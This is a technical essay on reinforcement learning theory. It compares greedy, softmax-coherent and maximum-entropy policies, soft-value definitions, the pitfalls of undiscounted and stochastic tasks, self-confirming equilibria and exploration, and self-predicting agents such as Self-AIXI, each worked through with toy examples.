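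Coherence under the greedy rule is in the upper left. Checking more states or letting the agent reconsider several moves together would close the gap. At the start of the race, an agent that compared whole plans would see that "ridge, then up", taken as a single option, wins every time. The resigned agent compares the forest only with taking the ridge and then doing whatever it would do there.

*Sequential Games* also gives a test for whether a coherent policy is optimal. The test keeps the policy's choices in the states it visits and replaces its choices everywhere else with the best ones. This doesn't change the agent's behavior, but it may change its Q-function. The original policy was optimal exactly when the repaired one is still greedy in the states it visits. For the resigned agent, the repair changes "down" to "up" on the ridge. The ridge is then worth log 1 and the forest log 3/4,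 so taking the forest is no longer greedy. The drawback is that the test requires working out the best play in states the agent has never entered.

### Tasks without a last step

The backward induction starts at the last step, so it doesn't apply to a task that never ends. In such a task, a policy can be greedy in every state, with accurate values, and still not be optimal.

Bertsekas (2015) gives a small example in *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming*. In each round, the agent can stay where it is at no cost or exit at a cost of 1. Exiting ends the process, and there is no discounting.

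An agent that always exits has a value of V = −1. If it stays for one round and then goes back to its policy, it pays nothing now and 1 in the next round, for the same total. The two actions tie, so exiting is greedy on the agent's own Q-function. It also satisfies the usual equation for an optimal value,

V = max(−1, V)

But the agent could stay forever and get a return of 0. Every number from −1 to 0 satisfies the equation, so it doesn't rule out exiting. *Policy iteration*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to greedy actions, can therefore stop at "always exit".

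The agent visits the state where it makes the wrong choice, so more exploration wouldn't help. No finite number of changes to its choices improves its return. If it stays for a thousand rounds and then exits, it still loses 1, and it can avoid that loss only by staying forever. In an example from Ray's slides, an agent chooses between *a* and *b* in every round and receives 1 only if it chooses *a* infinitely often. An agent that always chooses *b* receives nothing, and switching to *a* any finite number of times doesn't change that.

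The example doesn't depend on a final exit either. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes a task with two states, x and y, in which staying put has a reward of 0 and moving to the other state has a reward of −1. A policy that moves from x to y and then stays there has a value of −1 at x. Staying at x for one round before moving has the same value, so moving is greedy, even though staying at x forever would give a return of 0.

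In all these tasks, the agent can delay indefinitely at no cost. If staying cost even 0.01 per round, staying forever would cost an infinite amount, and exiting at once would be the right choice. Bertsekas shows that in a finite, deterministic task with no negative costs, policy iteration reaches the optimal values if every loop has a positive cost and the agent can always reach a zero-cost stopping state.

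Discounting also removes the problem. It multiplies each later reward by a factor γ below 1 for every round of delay. Staying once and then exiting is then worth −γ (−0.99 if γ = 0.99), which is better than the −1 from exiting immediately, so "always exit" is no longer greedy. The equation becomes V = max(−1, γV), and its only solution is V = 0.

A short argument extends this to every discounted task with bounded rewards. Suppose a policy is greedy on its own Q-function in every state, and let D be its largest shortfall from the optimal value in any state. In each state, the policy's Q-function rates its greedy action at least as highly as the action an optimal policy would take. Any shortfall must therefore come from later states, whose values fall short by at most D, or γD after discounting. So D ≤ γD, which is possible only if D = 0. The general condition, which *Sequential Games* calls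 *continuity at infinity*, is that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the total payoff.

Some tasks are hard to express with ordinary discounting. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) considers goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as returning to a charging station again and again. Researchers turn these goals into rewards for a learning algorithm, sometimes with a discount factor of 1. The value equation may then have several solutions, and an agent that uses the wrong one can choose worse actions. One remedy is to find the groups of states that the agent would never leave and in which it would never meet the requirement, and set their value to zero. The true value function is then the only solution.

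## Randomised choice and random outcomes

The resigned agent falls short because it never visits the ridge. An agent that randomizes its choices tries every option now and then, so it usually avoids this problem, but it loses some races by taking the worse trail. Randomness in the environment can also make soft values and expected returns rank actions differently, and the best action by one measure may be the worst by the other.

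### A coherent policy at every temperature

Karwowski and Douglas call a policy *Boltzmann-coherent* if it matches the softmax rule at temperature δ applied to its own soft Q-function. In the mountain race, the Boltzmann-coherent policy at temperature 1 takes the ridge 4/7 of the time. We can also find the coherent policy for any other temperature by working backward from the last move.

The agent always goes up on the ridge, so the ridge has a soft value of 0 and the forest log 3/4. At the start, softmax gives the ridge a weight of exp(0/δ) = 1 and the forest a weight of exp(log(3/4)/δ) = (3/4)^(1/δ). Therefore

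P(ridge) = 1 / (1 + (3/4)^(1/δ))

P(success) = P(ridge) + (1 − P(ridge)) × 3/4 = 3/4 + P(ridge)/4

| Temperature δ | P(ridge) | P(success) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.507 | 0.877 |
| 1 | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 | 25/28 ≈ 0.893 |
| 0.1 | 0.947 | 0.987 |

Each of these policies has zero incoherence at its own temperature, but none of them wins every race. The loss shrinks quickly as the temperature falls, and at 0.01 it is less than one race in a trillion.

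The race is unusually easy for high-temperature agents, because softmax gives zero probability to a branch that is certain to fail. Suppose the lower branch on the ridge let one runner in a thousand through. At a temperature of 10, the agent would then take that branch a third of the time, and the ridge would succeed only 67% of the time. The coherent agent would lean slightly toward the forest and win 71% of its races. Above a temperature of about 6.3, the forest is the better trail for this agent, for the same reason that the back road is better for the driver who always misses her junction.

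If no action is certain to fail, softmax also removes the problem of unvisited states. A coherent policy must then give every action some probability, so it visits every state it could reach, and κ covers all of them. In a task with a fixed number of steps, backward induction shows that there is exactly one coherent policy for each temperature. The resigned agent counts as coherent under softmax only because its fall into the chasm is certain.

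### Three values called "soft"

Researchers call several different values "soft", and the differences involve *entropy*, H(π) = −Σ π log π, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69, and a policy that always makes the same choice has zero entropy.

The table gives the values of the ridge and the forest at a temperature of 1, for an agent that goes up on the ridge and tosses a coin in the forest.

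| Soft value of a state | Formula | Ridge | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average under the agent's own policy | log Σ π exp Q | 0 | −0.29 |
| Log-sum-exp | log Σ exp Q | 0 | 0.41 |
| Return plus entropy | Σ π Q + H(π) | 0 | 0.41 |

The first is Karwowski and Douglas's definition, and its exponential is a probability of success. Log-sum-exp adds the exponentials instead of averaging them, so two branches that each succeed three times in four give the forest 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, which can't be a probability. Log-sum-exp equals the highest sum of return and entropy that any choice rule can get in that state. Maximizing this sum over a whole task is *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning. At other temperatures, the entropy is multiplied by δ.

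A maximum-entropy agent at a temperature of 1 gives the ridge a weight of 1 and the forest a weight of 1.5, so it takes the ridge with probability 1/2.5 = 2/5. An agent that naively conditions a coin-tossing prior on success takes the ridge with the same probability.

This is expected because Levine shows that, in a deterministic environment, conditioning a uniform prior on success makes each run's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and that this distribution maximizes return plus entropy. The four runs of the race have weights of 1, 0, 3/4 and 3/4, so the ridge's share is again 2/5. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) uses a related version that penalizes the KL divergence from a reference policy. With a coin toss as the reference, the soft values are log 1/2 for the ridge and log 3/4 for the forest, the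 same values the naive agent uses.

By Karwowski and Douglas's definition, the 2/5 policy is incoherent, with κ = 0.06 at a temperature of 1. It passes a different consistency test perfectly. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy π maximizes return plus entropy if there are state values V such that, for every state and action,

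V(s) − γV(s′) = r(s, a) − δ log π(a|s)

In the race, γ and δ are both 1 and the start's value is log 2.5 = 0.92. For the ridge, the left side is 0.92 − 0 and the right side is −log 0.4 = 0.92. For the forest, both sides are 0.51.

Karwowski and Douglas explain this behavior by saying that the agent undervalues the ridge because it wrongly expects to toss a coin there. In the maximum-entropy account, the agent knows it will go up on the ridge but adds value to the forest because it will have a free choice there. Measured by return plus entropy, the policy that takes the ridge 4/7 of the time is the worse one, falling about 0.06 short of the maximum.

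### Expecting to quit

In an endless task, the choice of soft value can matter much more. Suppose an agent can continue for a reward of 0.2 or quit for nothing, and faces the same choice in every round until it quits. It discounts by 0.99 per round and applies softmax at a temperature of 1 to its ordinary Q-function. Let q be the value of continuing. Quitting is worth 0, so the agent continues with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−q)), and an accurate forecast requires

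q = 0.2 + 0.99 × p × q

One solution is q ≈ 20, and an agent with this value almost never quits. Another is q ≈ 0.53. That agent quits 37% of the time in every round, because continuing is worth little to someone who will probably quit soon. (A third solution, near 2.6, is unstable, since a small error in the forecast would grow.)

Both agents correctly predict their own expected returns and use the same rule at the same temperature, but the first earns about 20 and the second about 0.33. The second agent faces this choice in every round, so its mistake doesn't depend on an unvisited state. A greedy agent couldn't make this mistake, because any q that solves the equation is positive, so it would always continue.

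In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) published what they believe is the first example of a task with two such solutions. The task has two states and a discount factor of 0.98. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, never settled on this task because noise in its updates kept moving it from one solution to the other. *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that each of these solutions is also a point where a policy gradient method with an entropy bonus stops making changes.

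Log-sum-exp avoids the ambiguity. Changing every Q-value by at most x changes the log-sum-exp by at most x, and discounting shrinks that change, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. In the quitting example, the solution is about 20. Asadi and Littman propose *mellowmax*, which takes the logarithm of the average exponential and also has a single solution. That solution can still be poor, since mellowmax with its parameter set to 1 gives continuing a value of only 0.44.

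### The value of having a choice

A maximum-entropy agent values the forest more than either of its branches. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives this from four axioms about how an agent should choose.

- *Expected utility.* The agent ranks lotteries over deterministic plans by their expected utility. All the randomness in these lotteries comes from outside the agent.
- *Dynamic consistency.* If two plans begin with the same action, the agent ranks them by what follows.
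- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values. An action's own probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared.
- *Monotonicity.* Better actions get higher probabilities, and improving an action never makes the whole choice less valuable.

Pitis also assumes that the agent averages over chance events in the usual way when its own random choice comes next. Under this assumption, an agent with at least three actions satisfies the axioms about choice if and only if it chooses actions by softmax at some temperature and values each state by log-sum-exp.

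The proof starts with the choice rule. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two actions' probabilities when their values differ by d. Comparing three actions in a row gives ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, so the choice rule is softmax. The proof then derives the value of a choice. This value must be the same whatever order actions are added to the menu, so the loss from removing an action with probability p must be −δ log(1 − p).

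For example, each forest branch has a probability of 1/2, so removing one costs log 2 at a temperature of 1. The forest is worth log 3/4 with one branch and log 3/2 with both. (The race illustrates the formula but doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. With only two actions in each state, the axioms also allow other rules.)

Pitis interprets the entropy bonus as an *option premium*, the value of choosing for oneself instead of having an outcome imposed. One objection is that the bonus violates the Independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that a lottery is worth the weighted average of its prizes. A coin toss between two identical branches should then be worth the same as either branch. Pitis replies that Independence should apply to chance but not to choice, because an agent that tosses the coin itself could still change its mind, while it has to accept the result if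 the environment tosses the coin.

This reply explains how someone could accept both expected utility and an entropy bonus, but it doesn't show that the bonus is worth having. In the race, the agent learns nothing on its way to the forest, so being able to change its mind there can't help it win. In a task where the agent might learn something useful first, flexibility has value, but the ordinary Q-function already includes that value if the model includes the new information. Pitis acknowledges that the axioms don't explain why choice is valuable in itself, and assumes that it is.

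The bonus also depends on how we count the options. Although the mountain stays the same, merging the two identical forest branches raises the maximum-entropy agent's chance of taking the ridge from 2/5 to 4/7, and splitting the forest into ten identical branches lowers it to 12%. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, and softmax gives those ten about 91% of the probability. Karwowski and Douglas's coherent policies have the same problem whenever the duplicates belong to the same choice. But the values of those policies, unlike log-sum-exp values, aren't higher for states that offer many identical options.

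### Does cooling always help?

Pitis proves that the actual return of a maximum-entropy policy never falls as the temperature falls. Let π₁ be the best policy at a low temperature δ₁, and π₂ the best at a higher temperature δ₂. Each does at least as well as the other on its own objective:

J(π₁) + δ₁H(π₁) ≥ J(π₂) + δ₁H(π₂)

J(π₂) + δ₂H(π₂) ≥ J(π₁) + δ₂H(π₁)

Here H is the total entropy over a run. Adding the two lines shows that H(π₂) ≥ H(π₁), and the first line then gives J(π₁) ≥ J(π₂). With discount factor γ and |A| actions, the loss is at most δ log|A| / (1 − γ).

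This proof doesn't cover Boltzmann-coherent policies, which don't maximize such an objective in tasks with several steps. Lowering the temperature can make these policies worse. Suppose a runner can take a road that always succeeds or enter a maze with 10,000 exits. One exit always succeeds, and each of the others succeeds one time in a thousand.

| Temperature | Success, Boltzmann-coherent | Success, maximum-entropy |
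|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% | 16.8% |
| 0.75 | 85.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 99.5% |

At a temperature of 1, the coherent agent would find the good exit only 9% of the time if it entered the maze. Its value estimates account for this, so it usually takes the road. At 0.75, it would find the exit half the time, so it enters the maze more often and therefore fails more often. Its expected return in log-probabilities also falls, from −0.53 to −0.98. At 0.5, it almost always finds the good exit.

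The maximum-entropy agent improves steadily, as Pitis's result predicts, but it starts much lower. At a temperature of 1, it enters the maze 92% of the time because its objective rewards having 10,000 options, even though nearly all are bad.

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found the same problem in control tasks. In their toy example, the agent first moves to a good state or a bad state. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn +1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that can pick one of the +1 actions should go to the good state. But at a temperature of 1, the good state has a soft value of about −0.6 and the bad state about −0.3. The bad state's soft value is higher because a maximum-entropy agent can choose freely among all the actions there. Soft Actor-Critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm,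 learned to go to the bad state, while PPO, a policy gradient method, learned to go to the good one.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding states like these to a task can make the gap between the maximum-entropy policy and the truly optimal one as large as we like. This doesn't contradict Pitis's limit, because that limit depends on a finite number of actions and their construction uses a continuous range of actions. In their quadrotor experiments, Soft Actor-Critic did well with simplified physics but always failed with a more realistic model, which PPO could handle. They don't reject entropy bonuses altogether, since the bonus helps in tasks that reward robust exploration.

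### A noisy hand or a different goal

We can describe a softmax policy as an imperfect attempt to get the highest return, or as a perfect attempt to get something else.

If an agent adds an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution to each of its values and then picks the option with the highest total, its choices follow softmax exactly. Karwowski and Douglas's values suit such an agent because they measure its actual chance of success, errors included. A Boltzmann-coherent agent forecasts its own errors perfectly but still loses races because of them.

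The second description fits maximum-entropy policies, which by definition maximize return plus entropy. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) shows that maximizing this sum can protect an agent against an adversary who changes its rewards.

However, we can too easily find a goal that makes a policy optimal. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) uses the reward r(s, a) = log π(a|s) in one of its proofs. With this reward and a temperature of 1, any policy π maximizes return plus entropy. The coin-tosser, for example, is optimal if every move has a reward of log 1/2. So calling a policy optimal in this sense is informative only if the reward was fixed beforehand.

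The reward in the race was set beforehand, and the aim is to win. By that standard, the 2/5 policy falls short however we explain its choices, because in every hundred races it loses 15 that it could have won. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes the same point about regularized objectives in general. They introduce an error, and the policy that is best for such an objective may not be optimal for the original reward.

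The temperature is also meaningful only if the scale of the rewards is fixed. Pitis notes that doubling all rewards has the same effect on a softmax policy as halving the temperature. In the race, a temperature of 1 has a definite meaning only because the rewards are log-probabilities.

### A gamble with the wrong odds

So far, nothing random has affected where an agent goes next. Now suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of −1 and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or −10.

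| Action | Expected return | Soft value | Exponential of soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.368 |
| Gamble | −5 | log((1 + e^(−10))/2) ≈ −0.693 | 0.500 |

An agent that is greedy on its soft Q-function takes the gamble, and its expected return is −5 instead of −1. The task has no other choices, so the policy is deterministic and greedy in every state. Such a policy would be optimal in a deterministic environment.

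Making the gamble worse barely changes its soft value. If the bad outcome were −1,000, the expected return would be −500, but the soft value would still be about −0.693. The Boltzmann-coherent agent does worse at lower temperatures. It gambles 58% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 96% at 0.1, so its expected return falls from −3.3 to −4.8.

One explanation is that soft values are a form of *exponential utility*, which *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) traces to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972. For a random total reward X and a number λ,

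(1/λ) × log E[exp(λX)] ≈ E[X] + (λ/2) × Var[X]

The approximation holds when λX varies little. A negative λ penalizes variance and describes an agent that avoids risk. The soft value of a policy is the case λ = 1, which rewards variance and describes an agent that seeks risk. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) accordingly calls control as inference inherently risk-seeking. (*Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) adds a qualification: the usual method's equations resemble those of risk-seeking control but aren't identical to them.)

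Exponential utility also makes the choice depend on the units of reward. If we halve every reward, the sure option has a soft value of −0.5 and the gamble about −0.686, so the agent now takes the sure option, even though the ranking by expected return doesn't change.

Levine gives another explanation. The agent acts as if it could influence chance, which in reality it can't. Conditioning on success changes the coin's odds as well as the agent's actions. Given success, the probability that the gamble gave a reward of 0 rather than −10 is about 99.995%. With those odds, the expected reward is almost 0, so nearly all of the soft value comes from a penalty for how far they differ from the true odds. That penalty is the KL divergence between the two, about 0.693.

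### When the gamble is right

If the rewards are log-probabilities of success, the agent should gamble. The sure option succeeds with probability e^(−1), or 37% of the time. The gamble gives certain success half the time and almost certain failure otherwise, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Choosing by expected return averages the logarithms, so the agent would take the sure option and succeed 13 fewer times in every hundred attempts.

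For this goal, the guarantee from deterministic environments still holds. The exponentials of soft values follow the ordinary rules of probability even when outcomes are random, so the same backward induction shows that a policy that is greedy on its soft Q-function in every state maximises the chance of success. The problem comes from treating money or points as log-probabilities, which they are not.

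Karwowski and Douglas define J as the expected sum of rewards. The gamble is therefore a counterexample to their Corollary 4.15, where they state that an optimal policy's incoherence stays finite as the temperature falls to zero.

| Policy | Expected return | κ at δ = 1 | κ at δ = 0.1 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure −1 | −1 | 0.86 | 3.11 | infinite |
| Gamble | −5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 |

The policy with the best expected return fails the test, and the worse one passes. The corollary does hold for the probability of success. Karwowski and Douglas point out that conditioning makes an agent too optimistic about random environments, and they say their understanding of such environments is limited to negative results.

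### Repairs

Levine's repair is to hold the environment's odds fixed and let inference change only the policy. The soft Q-function then uses a plain average over the next states:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′)

The gamble is now worth −5, so a greedy agent takes the sure option. A softmax agent still gambles occasionally, which lowers its expected return as described earlier. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses the same restriction and notes that without it, the inferred odds shift toward high-value states.

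The entropy bonus needs a similar correction. The entropy of a whole run includes the randomness of the environment, so the gamble's coin toss would add log 2 to the bonus even though the agent didn't choose the result. At a temperature of 1, an even gamble between 0 and −3 would then score −1.5 + 0.69 = −0.81 and look better than a sure −1. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore recommends *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices.

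Models that learn from records need a different fix, because the records mix luck with skill. In the example above, only gamblers score 0, so a model conditioned on a score of 0 will always gamble. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) demonstrates the problem in a game with one safe action and two gambles, and in a version of Connect Four where the opponent occasionally fails to block an easy win. The paper proposes ESPER, which groups similar runs and conditions the model on each group's average score instead of the score of a single run. Lucky and unlucky gamblers are then in the same group, which averages −5, so a model conditioned on the best available average takes the sure −1.

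## Value estimates that are never corrected

The measure of incoherence uses a policy's exact values, but real agents estimate values from experience, and their choices determine what they experience. An agent can therefore keep a wrong estimate because it never takes the actions that would test it.

### One bad day on the ridge

Suppose the runner in the mountain race always goes up on the ridge, but bad weather now lowers the ridge's success rate to 90%. The forest's is 75%. The runner doesn't know these rates, so they try each trail once and from then on take whichever has the better average.

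If the weather is bad on the agent's one ridge run and its first forest run succeeds, the ridge's average is 0 and the forest's will always be higher, so the agent never goes back to the ridge. This happens to 7.5% of such agents (0.1 × 0.75), and each of them loses 15 more races in every hundred than it needs to.

After a thousand races, the agent correctly expects to win about three races in four. It takes the trail it rates highest, and its forecasts about everything it does are accurate. Its only mistake is to underrate the ridge, and its races can't reveal this because it never runs there. An agent that overrates a trail usually corrects the mistake, because it takes the trail and sees the results.

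The resigned agent also values the ridge at 0, but its estimate is correct, so sending it there would only confirm the estimate. Sending the unlucky agent there a few times would probably change its estimate. Under the greedy rule, κ is zero for the resigned agent and infinite for the unlucky one, whose true values favor the ridge. But κ would also be zero for the unlucky agent if we computed it from that agent's own estimates.

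### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it as one where each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play but can be wrong about what would happen off it.

When the two people divide two apples, the proposer offers both, believing that the responder would refuse just one. In the Nash equilibrium described earlier, this belief is correct. If the responder would instead accept one apple, the belief is wrong, but the proposer keeps offering two and so never sees anything that contradicts it.

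*Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) narrows the definition by letting players use information about each other's payoffs. A proposer who knows that the responder prefers one apple to none has a reason to doubt that the responder would refuse an offer of one. This doesn't help the unlucky runner, who faces the weather rather than another player and so has no preferences to reason about. The runner has to try the ridge again or learn from someone who has.

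Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call these false beliefs "superstitions" and apply the idea to governments, which may misjudge the effects of economic policies they have never tried.

### Exploration

The simplest remedy is to choose at random now and then. If the unlucky agent does this in 10% of its races, it takes the ridge in one race in twenty, and eventually learns that the ridge is better and switches. It still takes the forest in one race in twenty, so it wins 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 89.25% of its races. It therefore loses less than one more race in a hundred than if it always took the ridge, compared with fifteen more when it was stuck taking the forest.

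A *Bayesian* agent, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in, can explore more selectively. Suppose it initially considers every success rate for the ridge equally likely. After one failure, it expects the ridge to succeed a third of the time. If it considered only the next race, it would take the forest, but an agent that plans ahead also counts the value of what it might learn on the ridge.

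Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that when the class of possible environments is very broad, a Bayesian agent that plans perfectly may never learn to act optimally. *Thompson sampling* explores more. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. After one failure on the ridge, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the agent draws a success rate above 75% and goes back.

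A belief is hardest to correct when the agent expects that testing it would be disastrous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes "dogmatic" agents that expect a catastrophe if they ever depart from their current policy. If a runner is sure that leaving the forest trail would be fatal, nothing it could learn on the ridge seems worth the trip.

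### How much a small error can cost

Suppose an agent has explored enough that its estimate for every state and action is within ε of the true Q-value of its own policy. Suppose also that it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

In a discounted task with exact values, the largest shortfall D from the optimal value satisfied D ≤ γD, so it had to be zero. Now the agent may overrate its own choice by ε and underrate a better one by ε, which adds up to 2ε at each step:

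D ≤ 2ε + γD, so D ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

This is the standard bound on the loss from acting greedily on imperfect values. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a general version of the step behind the bound, which holds even when the environment depends on the whole history.

The loss can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in every round, and the left button gives a reward of 0.02 while the right gives nothing. An agent that always presses the right button has true Q-values of 0.02 for left and 0 for right. If it estimates both at 0.01, each estimate is off by 0.01, and always pressing the right button is a greedy choice because the estimates are tied. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses 0.02 × 100 = 2, which equals the bound. With γ = 0.999, it would lose 20 from the same error.

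The bound applies only if the estimates are also accurate for actions the agent doesn't take. The unlucky runner's estimates are accurate for the actions it takes, but its estimate for the ridge is off by 0.9.

### Too few parameters

In a small task, an agent can store a separate value for every action in every state. Large tasks have too many states for this, so agents use a formula with fewer parameters, which makes them treat some states alike. Errors in the value estimates may then remain even with more data.

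Wagner (2013), in *Optimistic policy iteration and natural actor-critic*, illustrates the problem with a task that has two decision points. We can think of them as two forks in a trail. At the first, going right ends the run with no points, and going left leads to the second fork. There, left earns 1/4 of a point and right earns a full point. The agent has only one value for "left" and one for "right", so it has to go left with the same probability p at both forks. Its expected score is

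p × (p × 1/4 + (1 − p) × 1) = p − (3/4)p²

The best choice is p = 2/3, for an expected score of 1/3. (An agent with separate values for each fork could go left and then right, for a full point.)

A greedy agent never settles on a policy in this task. If it always goes left, going left is worth 1/4 at both forks. Going right is worth 0 at the first fork and 1 at the second, for an average of 1/2, so the agent switches to going right. It then reaches only the first fork, where going right is worth 0 and going left once would lead to a return of 1. It switches back to going left, and the cycle repeats.

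A softmax agent at a temperature of 1 does settle, at p ≈ 0.53. Its estimates are the correct averages for its policy, and its policy is exactly the softmax of those estimates. But its expected score is about 0.320, and it could get 0.333 by going left two thirds of the time.

The agent can't stay at the best policy, 2/3, because the two actions have the same average value there, 0.4. If one were better, the agent could improve by choosing it more often. Softmax gives actions with equal values equal probabilities, so an agent that starts at the best policy and evaluates it correctly will move toward choosing each action half the time.

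Wagner proves that this happens in general for *soft-greedy* methods, which repeatedly estimate a policy's values and then apply softmax to them. The theorem assumes that the estimates are a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and that the estimation method is unbiased (for example, averaging the results of complete runs). It applies whether a method fully replaces the old estimates in each round or moves them only part of the way toward the new ones. None of these methods can settle on an optimal policy unless that policy chooses uniformly at random. In the example, if going left twice earned nothing, the best policy would be to choose by coin toss, and the method could settle on it.

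A second theorem rules out getting arbitrarily close to an optimal policy, with the same exception. It also assumes that returns are bounded, that the gradient changes smoothly with the policy, and that the temperature doesn't fall to zero.

Lowering the temperature brings the resting point closer to the best policy, but the agent may no longer reach it. At a temperature of 0.2, the resting point in the example is p ≈ 0.59. If the agent fully replaces its estimates each round, it ends up alternating between going left about 28% of the time and about 91% of the time. It settles if it moves its estimates only a fifth of the way toward their new values each round.

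Wagner shows that reducing the temperature and the size of these partial moves together leads to *natural actor-critic* methods, a type of policy gradient method. These methods can converge to a policy that no small change would improve. The same conflict doesn't arise when the agent can tell all the states apart and has a separate value for each action. An optimal policy can then be deterministic, and the best action still has the highest value however often the agent already takes it.

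Wagner acknowledges that the loss may be negligible in practice, as it is in this example. The loss for greedy methods with approximate values also has known bounds, but Wagner notes that these bounds can permit very bad solutions.

### Agents that forecast their own actions

An agent's beliefs about its own future choices can also go uncorrected, which matters especially for agents that use these beliefs in place of planning.

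*AIXI* is a theoretical Bayesian agent that considers a huge class of possible environments, typically every computable one. It plans by searching through everything it could do in the future, which is impossible in practice. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) proposes *Self-AIXI*, which predicts its own behavior instead of doing this search.

Self-AIXI forecasts its observations and rewards using a weighted mixture of possible environments, and its actions using a weighted mixture of possible policies. It takes the action with the highest Q-value, calculated assuming it will behave as forecast afterwards. Each choice becomes new evidence about what kind of policy it follows. As it learns to predict its own one-step improvements, later improvements build on them, so it can gradually get the benefit of planning many steps ahead.

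Suppose the agent in the original mountain race at first expects to toss a coin on the ridge. It values the ridge at 1/2 and takes the forest, like the underconfident agent. If it never visits the ridge, it may never learn that it would go up there. But suppose something sends it to the ridge, and it estimates its chance of going up as (times it went up + 1) / (visits + 2). After three visits, going up each time, it puts the chance at 4/5. The ridge now looks better than the forest, so it takes the ridge from then on.

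Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from AIXI goes to zero under two main conditions. The first, a *grain of truth* condition, is that its mixture of policies includes the policy it actually follows. This condition is hard to satisfy because the agent's policy depends on the mixture.

The second condition, which they call being *sensible off-policy*, limits how much worse the agent's forecast behavior can be after a departure from its usual path. The expected shortfall after the worst one-step departure must be less than 1/γ times the expected shortfall on the usual path, so with γ = 0.99 it can be only about 1% larger. The resigned agent fails this condition because its shortfall is 0 in the forest and 1 on the ridge, and no multiple of 0 reaches 1. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic cases.

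Even if both conditions hold, Self-AIXI only becomes as good as AIXI, which can fail to explore enough. Catt and colleagues compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

Wyeth and colleagues solve the first problem with a *reflective oracle*, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. They use it to construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The agent still forecasts and maximizes the same things, but it can now consistently treat its own policy as one it might be following. They don't prove that the agent becomes optimal, and they point out that nobody has shown the second condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

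Meulemans and colleagues study *embedded* agents, which use a single mixture of possible "universes". Each universe describes the agent and its surroundings together, so the agent's own action can be evidence about its surroundings. This matters most when the environment contains copies of the agent or predictions of it. The simplest version of the agent forecasts its actions and observations jointly. Like Self-AIXI, it takes the action with the highest Q-value, assuming that it will behave as forecast afterwards.

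If the true universe is in the mixture, the agent's forecasts become accurate along the path it actually follows. Meulemans and colleagues need several more assumptions, including a version of the off-policy condition, to show that the agent's choices also become nearly optimal by its own beliefs. They prove that this condition fails for *Solomonoff mixtures*, which include every computable hypothesis and favor the simpler ones. An agent that plans further ahead as time passes does not need the condition.

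In both cases, though, the agent is only guaranteed to end up acting well according to its beliefs and seeing nothing that contradicts them. This is a weak guarantee. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in any environment, every deterministic policy is self-consistent in this sense under some set of beliefs. For example, the agent might correctly predict everything that happens when it follows the policy, and believe that it would never receive any reward again if it deviated.

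### Adding exploration to self-prediction

Kim and Lee call the assumptions in the original Self-AIXI proof unjustified, and show that random exploration can replace the off-policy condition. Their version of Self-AIXI usually takes the action it rates highest, but sometimes picks one at random. If the grain of truth condition holds, its value eventually stays close to the best achievable from its current situation, within a margin that depends on the exploration rate.

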